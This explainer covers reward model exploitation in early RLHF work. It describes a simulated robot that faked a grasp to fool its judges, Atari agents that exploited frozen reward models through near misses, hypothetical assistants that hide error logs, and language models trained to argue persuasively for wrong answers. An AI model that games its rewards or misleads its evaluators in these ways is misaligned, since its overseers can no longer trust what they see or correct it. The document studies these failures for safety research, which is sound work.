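# Reward model exploitation in early preference-learning experiments, 2017 to 2020

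## How does a system learn a reward from human preferences, and where can that go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a machine learning system toward a goal that people can recognize but struggle to write as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's behaviors, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to earn a high score from that network. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to simulated robots, Atari video games and language models. Several of the resulting systems earned high scores for behavior that nobody wanted. This outcome is broadly called reward model exploitation, and it has more than one cause.

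### The trouble with hand-written rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a video game frame or a robot's joint angles, takes an action, and then gets a reward. Its policy maps observations to probabilities over actions, and training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more total reward become more likely. The reward is the only description of the task used in training, so training cannot correct for anything the reward's designer left out.

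OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The trained agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

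Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that such cases have general causes, rather than resulting from a careless choice of reward. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally tracks cleaning, it can pour bleach down the drain. They called this reward hacking. They also noted that a designer sometimes needs hours to judge a result well, and nobody can do that for every step of training. One of their suggestions was to train a model that predicts the reward from a small number of careful judgments.

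Amodei and colleagues also noted that a learned reward may itself be open to hacking if it takes pathologically high values somewhere in the large space of possible inputs. OpenAI warned in the same post of "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no real goal. Researchers had therefore described the main hazard of learned rewards before experiments showed it.

### The 2017 algorithm

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between the two laboratories, brought preference learning to modern neural networks. It addressed tasks that a person can judge but might not be able to demonstrate. Few people could show a robot with a very non-human body how to move, for example. A person also could not provide every reward, because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Earlier researchers had learned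 rewards from preferences in much smaller problems, often with hand-coded features, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues presented scale as their main contribution.

Their system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, connected by three processes. The reward model, which the paper calls the reward predictor, takes an observation and an action and outputs a number.

In the first process, the policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximize the sum of the reward model's outputs. The environment's own reward is not used. The team therefore blacked out the score display in the Atari games. They also removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, because an early ending would have leaked information about the task.

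In the second process, software cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the agent's recent behavior and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair. Most judges were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in it. They took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. To make good use of this time, the team trained several reward models, usually three, on different samples of the labels and showed the judges the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The team called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks picking pairs at random worked better.

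In the third process the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far (in the Atari runs, on the latest 3,000).

The three processes run at the same time. Clips go from the policy to the judges, labels from the judges to the reward model, and the updated reward model back to the policy. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) note in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's own account of the work, that this lets a person spot and correct undesired behavior as it develops. As the policy improves, it also reaches situations that an untrained policy never reached, and fresh clips let the judges see them. However, the reward keeps changing while the policy trains, so the team chose learning algorithms that tolerate this. They also concentrated the labels early in training. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from a policy with random initial weights, and the labeling rate fell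 as training went on.

### From comparisons to numbers

A judge says only "left" or "right", yet the policy needs a number at every step. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that estimates scores from pairwise choices. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ for the observation and action at step $t$, and $\hat r$ for the reward model. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

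$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

To predict how likely a person is to prefer the first of two clips, the method adds up the reward model's outputs over each clip, exponentiates the two sums, and takes the first clip's share of the total. Suppose the outputs sum to 2 over the first clip and to 1 over the second. The exponentials are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted preference for the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Sums of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference between the sums matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Because comparisons leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, the team rescaled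 the outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that these predictions match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{labeled pairs}} \big[\, m \log p + (1-m)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of a pair, and $m$ records the answer. It is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and one half for a tie. In the worked case, a person who picks the first clip adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. A person who picks the second adds $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the next update raises the outputs along the second clip relative to those along the first. A single label carries no information about which moment in the clip decided the matter. The network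 can separate the moments only over many comparisons, by picking up which sights tend to appear in the winning clips.

People also misclick and lose concentration, even when the right answer is obvious. The formula above doesn't account for this, because its prediction approaches certainty as the gap between the sums grows. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. In the worked case, this lowers the prediction only slightly, from 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. The effect is much larger when the sums are far apart. With a gap of 10, the plain formula predicts the winner with 99.995% confidence, and one contrary label adds 10 to the loss. Under the 10% assumption, the prediction can never exceed 95%, and the same label adds about 3, so one careless click affects the reward model much less.

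### What a few hundred comparisons achieved

The team first tried tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only for grading. They collected 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, and also ran versions in which a program answered every query according to the true reward. With 700 of these synthetic labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. People did better than the program on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, where the instructions told them to favor an upright robot and this turned out to help.

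Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels beat the team's standard reinforcement learning baseline, because random exploration seldom leads to passing a car and the judges rewarded any progress toward doing so. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Leike and colleagues say that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout. Each human-label result, for both robots and games, comes from a single run, so small differences between the curves mean little.

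Other tests used tasks with no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour to make. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and a few other quantities. It worked, but they found the resulting flip a lot less elegant. Other agents learned to run on one leg (800 comparisons) and to drive level with other cars in Enduro instead of passing them (about 1,300).

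Human judges saw less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model alone scored the rest. This saved human work but made the method vulnerable to the reward model's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about 5 hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for the run. Because the two costs were so close, further savings on labels would not have gained them much.

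### One score for a whole text

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied the method to language models, which generate text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The policy is the language model, an observation is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. The models were trained to continue a passage in a given style or to summarize an article.

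A robot's reward model gives an output at every step, and the fitting adds these up over a clip. The main change for text is that the reward model takes the prompt $x$ and the complete continuation or summary $y$ and returns a single score $r(x, y)$. Reinforcement learning then has to assign credit for that score among several dozen tokens.

Ziegler and colleagues showed each judge four continuations at a time, since reading the prompt is most of the effort and four options spread that cost. The probability of a choice is again a share of exponentials, now over four scores. If the best text scores 2 and the other three score 1, the predicted chance that a judge picks the best is about 48%. (The paper prints its loss without the leading minus sign, which a quantity to be minimized needs.) Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to pairs.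 Their loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again with single scores in place of sums, and scores of 2 and 1 give 73% as before. Both teams built the reward model from a language model with a new output layer on top, so that it started with some grasp of the text it had to score. Both also subtracted a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the language model that training started from.

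### When the labels arrive

The 2017 system collected labels throughout training, which Ziegler and colleagues call online collection. In offline collection, judges label only outputs of the original model, and all the labels arrive before the policy starts to train. Offline collection is much simpler to run, but the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. By the end of training, the reward model may be scoring texts or game positions quite unlike any the judges compared. Christiano and colleagues had already seen offline labels lead to bizarre play in Pong.

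Online collection has its own drawbacks. The 2019 system interleaved labeling, reward model training and policy training, so a bug in any one of them broke the whole run. Quality control was also harder, because some of a poor worker's answers might already have gone into the reward model by the time the labeling company identified that person. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the best approach was a middle course they called batched collection. Researchers gather a large round of labels, fit the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and then gather another round on the new policy's outputs.

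Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan a year later. They call it "the offline setting", which can be confusing because they alternated between large rounds of labeling and retraining, a process called batched collection in the 2019 terminology. Both offline and batched training use a frozen reward model, which receives no further labels while a policy trains against it. In batched collection, however, the judges eventually see what the policy produced after training against that model.

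### From intention to policy

The designers' intention reaches the policy through several steps. The designers explain their intention to human judges, who look at clips or texts and label them. The reward model is trained to fit those labels. Training code takes the reward model's score, usually modifies it, and passes it to the learning algorithm, which changes the policy. A fault at any step can give unwanted behavior a high final reward, so it helps to name faults by the step where they occur.

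**Evaluator error** occurs when judges prefer the wrong behavior, because they cannot see enough or because they rely on a shortcut, and the reward model learns their mistake. For example, a model might answer history questions for judges who have one minute per answer and no reference books. If the judges tend to trust answers with exact dates, the reward model learns that preference, and the policy learns to give exact dates whether or not they are correct. In 2017 OpenAI reported a similar case in which a simulated robot only appeared to grasp an object.

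The Bradley-Terry fit does not protect against this. Random slips mostly cancel out over many labels, and the 10% assumption softens the rest, but the fitting procedure cannot distinguish a habit that the judges share from a preference. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark paper on preference-based reinforcement learning, makes the related point that leaving people's systematic biases out of the model can lead to poor inference about what they prefer. More labels from the same people under the same conditions only increase the reward model's confidence. Those people will not catch the fault in a final evaluation either. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to grade a model with the same group that supplied its labels.

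**Reward model error** occurs when the reward model scores a behavior higher than the judges would have. Suppose a simulated car is learning to park, and in every clip the judges liked, it stood between two white lines. The reward model learns to rely on white lines near the wheels. It then gives a high score to stopping on a pedestrian crossing, which has more white lines than any parking bay, and the car learns to stop there. The judges never saw a clip of this and would have rejected it. Leike and colleagues explain that when feedback stops early, the agent keeps exploring, so the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has no labels, and some estimates come out too high. Training pushes the policy toward behavior with high estimated reward, including behavior whose reward is overestimated.

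An **implementation error** occurs when the labels and the reward model are sound but the training code uses the score wrongly. For example, a summarizer's reward model might give negative scores to weak summaries and positive scores to good ones, while the code gives unfinished summaries a default score of zero without running the reward model on them. Early in training, nearly every finished summary scores below zero, so the policy learns never to finish.

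A fairly direct way to tell these apart is to show the unwanted behavior to the original judges under the original conditions. If they like it, the fault is an evaluator error, and the judges need a better view or better instructions. If they reject it, the next step is to check the reward model's output for the same behavior. A high output means a reward model error, which new labels on that behavior may correct. A low output means that something went wrong between the reward model and the policy, so the next thing to check is the code. Real cases can mix these errors, and the judges' verdict is not always clear. When the 2019 researchers themselves picked the best of four sampled texts, two of them agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

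An error in a human label is always an error relative to somebody's intention. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) graded its agents by game score and listed two sources of error in human labels, which were plain mislabeling and a mismatch between what the person wants and what the game counts. In one example, the judges penalized the player's death, but the Atari score did not. The judges saw the clips correctly and reported what they thought of them, so their labels count as errors only because the researchers had made the score the standard.

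## How did a simulated robot appear to grasp an object it was not holding?

A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp items instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI described this case on June 13, 2017, in the post announcing the method, as an example of how agents could learn policies that "trick the evaluators". The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators estimate depth, and wrote that this addressed "this particular problem".

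OpenAI did not report the number of runs, how often the false grasp occurred, or how the robot's grasping compared before and after the change. The research paper by Christiano and colleagues describes no grasping task in its main text or appendices. Its appendix includes the judges' instructions for eight robots. The closest to a grasping task is Reacher, in which an arm should bring a green dot near a red one. Any explanation of the false grasp therefore has to rely on the geometry of cameras and on how the published algorithm turns labels into reward.

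Christiano and colleagues knew that human judges miss things. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but the team removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. In the Pendulum task the pole could leave the screen, so the instructions told judges to prefer a visibly upright pendulum to one that was off screen. In both cases somebody could tell that information was missing, but a false grasp is harder to catch because the picture looks complete.

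### What a single camera leaves out

A camera records directions and loses distances. In the simplest model, a point at distance $X$ from the camera's central axis and at depth $Z$ appears in the image at

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where $f$ is a constant of the lens. Take a gripper 0.05 m off the axis at a depth of 0.5 m, and an object 0.10 m off the axis at a depth of 1.0 m. (These numbers are made up, since OpenAI published none.) The gripper appears at $f \times 0.05/0.5 = 0.1f$ and the object at $f \times 0.10/1.0 = 0.1f$. They share a point in the image while half a meter of air separates them.

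A gripper at half the distance from the camera looks twice as large, but this only helps a judge who knows how large it should look. Movement is a better clue. If the gripper slides 1 cm sideways, its image shifts by $0.02f$ while the object's image stays still, whereas an object in a real grip would move too. But this clue is missing if the gripper holds still for the second or two that a clip lasts. The "can't tell" answer doesn't help either, because a judge who sees what looks like a successful grasp has no reason to suspect that the view is inadequate.

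Suppose the judges cannot distinguish a clip of a real grasp from a clip of a false one. They call the comparison a tie or split evenly, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives both clips the same total reward. They also prefer either clip to a visible miss. If the two grasps score 2 and a miss scores 0, the reward model predicts an even split between the grasps and an 88% preference for either over the miss. If the judges choose in those proportions, its predictions are perfect.

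The policy can now earn a reward of 2 with either a real grasp or a false one, and the false one is much easier. For a real grasp, the gripper has to reach the right depth, get its fingers around the object and hold on, while for a false one it only has to stop somewhere on the line between the lens and the object. If attempts at a real grasp succeed 60% of the time and attempts at a false one 95%, the average rewards are 1.2 and 1.9, so training favors the false grasp. The difference is probably larger at the start, since a gripper moving at random will cross the line of sight far more often than it will close on the object. By the time the policy can manage a real grasp, it may already be earning nearly the full reward from false ones.

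On this account, the error was the judges'. Collecting labels throughout training would not have corrected it, because the judges would have kept approving new clips of the false grasp. OpenAI's wording fits this reading, and so does its repair, which changed what the judges could see. The labels are not public, though, so a contribution from the reward model cannot be ruled out. It might have learned from clips of real grasps and given too much credit to false ones that few judges saw.

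### What the white lines could fix

Lines at fixed places in the scene can help judges see the gap between the gripper and the object, since the two may be level with different lines. Judges can then start to prefer real grasps, giving the reward model labels that distinguish real grasps from apparent ones. If the grasping run kept its old comparisons, as the published robotics runs did, the earlier misleading labels would still have had some influence unless someone discarded them.

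The lines help a viewer judge depth, but they would not show how firmly the fingers press or what happens behind them. A gripper at the correct depth that touches the object without holding it could still pass. A second camera at the side would show the half-meter gap directly, and a longer clip in which the arm has to lift the object would test the grip. Each of these fixes depends on someone first noticing the problem, and OpenAI did not report how the researchers noticed it.

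### Did the robot trick anyone?

The word "trick" suggests a plan. According to an IEEE Spectrum article on deceptive AI, an agent can intend to deceive only if it has a theory of mind, which involves understanding itself to some degree and working out what others want and believe. Nothing in the 2017 algorithm requires this. Training strengthens whatever happened to score well, so the policy needs no concept of a camera or a judge. Stick insects came to resemble twigs in a similar way, without having to think about birds, because birds ate the ones that looked less like twigs.

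Some definitions of deception leave out intent. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, defines it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A false grasp that the robot repeats because it earns approval fits this definition reasonably well. Calling the grasp deceptive in this sense describes its effect on the judges and why the robot keeps doing it, but leaves open what the network represents internally.

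### A theory of judges who see only part of the situation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mention the robot hand as an early case of the problem and build a theory of it around that definition. They call the method by its later name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In their model, the policy has access to the full state of the environment. The judge sees only an observation of what happened and forms a belief $B$, which assigns probabilities to the sequences of events that might have produced it. The judge then compares behaviors by their expected value under that belief, with the same Bradley-Terry randomness as before. However, the learning system treats the labels as if the judge had seen everything.

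Let $G(s)$ be the true value, or return, of a sequence of events $s$, and let $O(s)$ be what the judge sees of it. With unlimited comparisons, the system learns (up to a constant)

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

which is the value of $s$ as it looks to the judge. A policy's true performance $J$ is its average of $G$. Training instead maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, its average of $G_{\text{obs}}$.

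In the grasping robot example, a real grasp is worth 1, and a false grasp or a miss is worth 0. As before, the robot succeeds at real grasps 60% of the time and at false ones 95% of the time. Judges who see an apparent grasp believe with probability 0.8 that it is real, so they value both kinds at 0.8. In a third behavior, the robot grasps the object and then lifts it to the camera, which removes any doubt. This also succeeds 60% of the time, but the extra movement wastes effort, so each success is worth only 0.7. The last column repeats the calculation for suspicious judges, who believe an apparent grasp is real with probability only 0.3.

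| Policy | True performance $J$ | $J_{\text{obs}}$, trusting judges (0.8) | $J_{\text{obs}}$, suspicious judges (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain real grasp | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| False grasp | 0 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Grasp and lift to the lens | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Training selects a false grasp, which only appears to hold the object, when the judges are trusting. When they are suspicious, it selects a showy grasp, and the robot puts its effort into demonstrating that the grasp is real. Training never selects the plain grasp in either case, even though it is actually the best.

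Lang and colleagues define a behavior's overestimation error as the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and its underestimation error as the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$. Each is zero otherwise. In their terms, a policy shows **deceptive inflation** relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. It shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its true performance $J$ are both lower. In the trusting column, choosing the false grasp over the plain one raises the overestimation error from 0 to 0.76 and $J_{\text{obs}}$ from 0.48 to 0.76, which is deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because no real grasps remain for the judges to underrate. In the suspicious column, lifting the object to the lens reduces the underestimation error from 0.42 to 0 and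 lowers true performance by 0.18, which is overjustification.

The main theorem compares a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$ with one that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$. It states that the first policy must have a higher average overestimation error or a lower average underestimation error than the second, assuming that the same events always produce the same observation. For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The first policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so this difference is larger for it, which is only possible if its overestimation is higher or its underestimation is lower.

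In two examples, a software assistant installs packages while a judge reads a log. The first assistant can hide error messages, and learns to do so when judges take silence in the log as a sign of success. The second can print long, unwanted logs, and learns to do so when judges take silence as a sign that it skipped the work. In small simulations with artificial judges, the first assistant switched behavior exactly where the theory predicted, and the second did in all but four settings.

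Lang and colleagues show that telling the learning system what the judges could see sometimes solves the problem and sometimes cannot. In the grasping example, the system can learn from the trusting judges' labels only that 0.8 times the value of a real grasp plus 0.2 times the value of a false one equals 0.8. Values of 1 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.75 and 1, which would make the false grasp the better of the two. More labels from the same view cannot show which pair is correct. When the researchers gave the learner the judges' exact beliefs in four test cases where the standard method had failed, it found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

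The theory is a simplification. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not compute expected values over complete sequences of events, but they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. Later papers have built on the result. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies it to AI agents whose evaluators lack the time to read a full record of what the agent did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes, for some cases, training the reward model on exactly what the judges saw. In the 2017 robotics runs, the judges watched video while the reward model received numerical features of the robot's state. Matching the two would keep the reward model from linking the judges' approval to facts they never saw, and might let it judge better if it later received fuller data, but it would not help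 the judges see more.

### Can training mislead real people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea on human judges, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a language model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

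The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model had learned from people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For programming, the team had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked a program with about 2.4 simple tests on average, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

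Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. The readers had 3 minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the students had 10 minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning. The last column below shows the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted, counting only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

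| Setup | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The judges tried as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). But the texts had changed, and arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited invented evidence that sounded relevant. Wrong programs became harder to read, so judges relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8%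 of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's wrong attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

These numbers look like the false grasp on a larger scale, but the setup has drawn serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report two problems in the published code for the question-answering task. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded. The training code also cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened passages.

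Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both networks the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they removed the passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They found a milder version of the fault in the programming task. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. According to them, the original team defended the missing passages as a realistic stand-in for judges with little time, but the 2024 paper does not mention that passages were missing.

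The criticism does not affect the human measurements, because the judges had the passages and did accept more wrong answers. It does weaken the claim that an ordinary training setup produced the effect. In the question-answering runs, the policy usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognized it, so arguing more persuasively was about the only way to get a higher score. This is a more extreme version of the robot's situation, as if the robot could fake the grasp but not perform it. The result is also partly a reward model error, since the reward model did not have the passage. The programming result holds up better because the reward copied a real habit of the judges, but it rests on ten students and its p-value of 0.049 is just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Chandna and colleagues dispute the size of the effect and how far it applies to standard training,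 but not that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with Wen and colleagues' work but does not settle that dispute. It compared a language model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the earlier model. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures show that approval increased along with both kinds of language, but not that anyone came to believe something false.

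*RLHS* (2025) extends the argument to judges who can see everything but cannot predict what will happen next. A judge might have a perfect view of the robot's fingers around an object and still not know whether the grip will hold. The paper proposes hindsight simulation, in which the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving a verdict. For a grasping robot, that would mean showing the judge the robot trying to lift the object as well as the closed gripper.

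## What did Atari agents do when the reward model stopped receiving new labels?

The false grasp probably earned its reward because the judges could not see enough. That explanation does not apply to most of the Atari experiments, where the judge was a program with access to the game score. When agents in these experiments earned high reward for bad play, the error was in the reward model.

### Long volleys in Pong

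In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time to see what each contributed. In one test, they gathered all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it. They used 5,500 labels per game, all generated by a program, and averaged the results of three runs. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and each scores when the other misses. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The team did not report how often this happened. They concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL [reinforcement learning] rather than provided statically."

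In the game that DeepMind (2017) recorded, the agent had learned to keep hitting the ball back and forth rather than win or lose a point. The reward model apparently ranked a clip of a volley above a clip of a won point, although the program would have ranked the won point higher.

A likely reason is that the early clips contained almost no won points. An untrained Pong agent misses nearly every ball, so its clips show many lost points and a few lucky returns. A reward model trained on these clips can learn to score misses low and returns high, but it has to extrapolate the value of a won point. If its estimate is too low, the agent gets the most predicted reward from long volleys, which contain the most returns. Christiano and colleagues did not publish the reward model's outputs, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

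### Nine games with a hidden score

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* tested frozen reward models more directly. Borja Ibarz and his colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI used nine games. Six came from the 2017 experiments: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent that explores on its own rarely makes progress in them.

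To help the agent explore, the team gave it three to nine demonstration episodes of each game, played by an expert game tester. The agent first learned to imitate these, so its early clips showed some sensible play that the judge could usefully compare.

Training then ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. During each round, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained on its outputs. After each round, software picked random 25-step clips (about 1.7 seconds), the judge compared them in pairs, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 before the first round and 6,300 spread over training at a falling rate. Shorter schedules had as few as 1,133.

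The synthetic judge preferred whichever clip had the better game score. This let the team run many experiments without collecting human labels and made failures easier to diagnose. If an agent trained on synthetic labels played badly, either the reward model had failed to fit the labels or the agent had failed to maximize the learned reward.

Agents trained with both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in most of the games and outplayed humans in Pong and Enduro. Agents trained without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

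### How well the reward models fit

Ibarz and colleagues first checked the reward models by comparing each model's loss on the labels with the lowest loss any model could reach. That minimum is above zero because the judge sometimes calls two clips equal. The best possible prediction for such a pair is 50% for each clip, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

In Enduro, the agent played well even though the reward model's loss was more than four times the floor. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to the floor, but agents later exploited the reward models. Points are rare in these games, so many comparisons are ties between two clips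 in which nothing happened. A reward model can predict those ties perfectly and still be wrong about the rare clip in which the agent reaches for a key.

For the second check, the team plotted learned reward against game score over windows of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect reward model would put every point on a straight line. With synthetic labels, the points for most games fell reasonably close to one, especially over the longer windows. The team warned that agents could exploit the looser match over short windows wherever a badly timed reward was useful to them.

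These plots came from the play of a successfully trained agent, so they measured the reward model's accuracy only in situations that agent reached. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that reprinted some of the plots, names Hero as a game with a well-aligned reward model, but Hero was one of the three games in which a new agent exploited the frozen model.

### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

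For each game, the team froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing labels, even though learning should have been easier with a reward model that had already received all its labels and no longer changed. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The published curves for these three games, each from a single run, show the predicted reward rising while the game score falls sharply.

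The team posted videos of the exploits. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases in which AI systems met the letter of an objective but missed its purpose, quotes a short description of each:

- In Hero, the reward model rewarded actions that looked as if they would lead to shooting a spider but "barely miss it".
- In Montezuma's Revenge, it gave its reward too early, for an action that seemed to lead to grabbing a key but did not.
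- In Private Eye, it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but did not.

All three agents came close to scoring but did not score. The paper does not analyze the exploits individually, but its method suggests why the reward model gave near misses such high reward.

Each label applies to a whole clip. Suppose every clip of a successful key grab also shows the approach to the key, and the reward model gives 0.6 for the approach and 0.4 for the grab. A model that gave 0 for the approach and 1 for the grab would produce the same total of 1, so it would fit these clips equally well. As long as every approach ends in a grab, the comparisons cannot show which split is right.

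An agent can separate the two events by approaching the key and then backing away. Once it grabs the key, the key is gone, but it can repeat the approach as often as it likes. The learning algorithm in these experiments discounted future reward by 1% per step, so a reward 25 steps away counted for about 78% of its value. If the agent approaches the key every 25 steps, its discounted total is

$$0.6 \times (1 + 0.78 + 0.78^2 + \dots) \approx 2.7$$

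while approaching and grabbing once earns 1 (ignoring any points later in the game). The near miss is therefore worth more than the real thing to the agent, although its game score is zero. A spider that the agent shoots and a suspect that it captures would plausibly work the same way, since success removes the opportunity and a near miss preserves it.

Repeatable rewards also cause problems when the reward isn't learned from labels. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) mentions agents in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist that loop through the same movements for a small repeated reward. The game does award those points, whereas in the frozen-model experiments it awarded nothing for a near miss, so a judge who saw one could have corrected the reward model.

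### Why training finds the errors

A neural network usually predicts well only on inputs that resemble its training data. Machine learning researchers call a change in the inputs distribution shift. The frozen reward models had learned from clips of the policies in one training run. A new agent starting from scratch explores differently, and those clips don't cover some of its behavior.

Training favors behaviors whose reward the model has overestimated, even if its errors on unfamiliar behavior are as often too low as too high.

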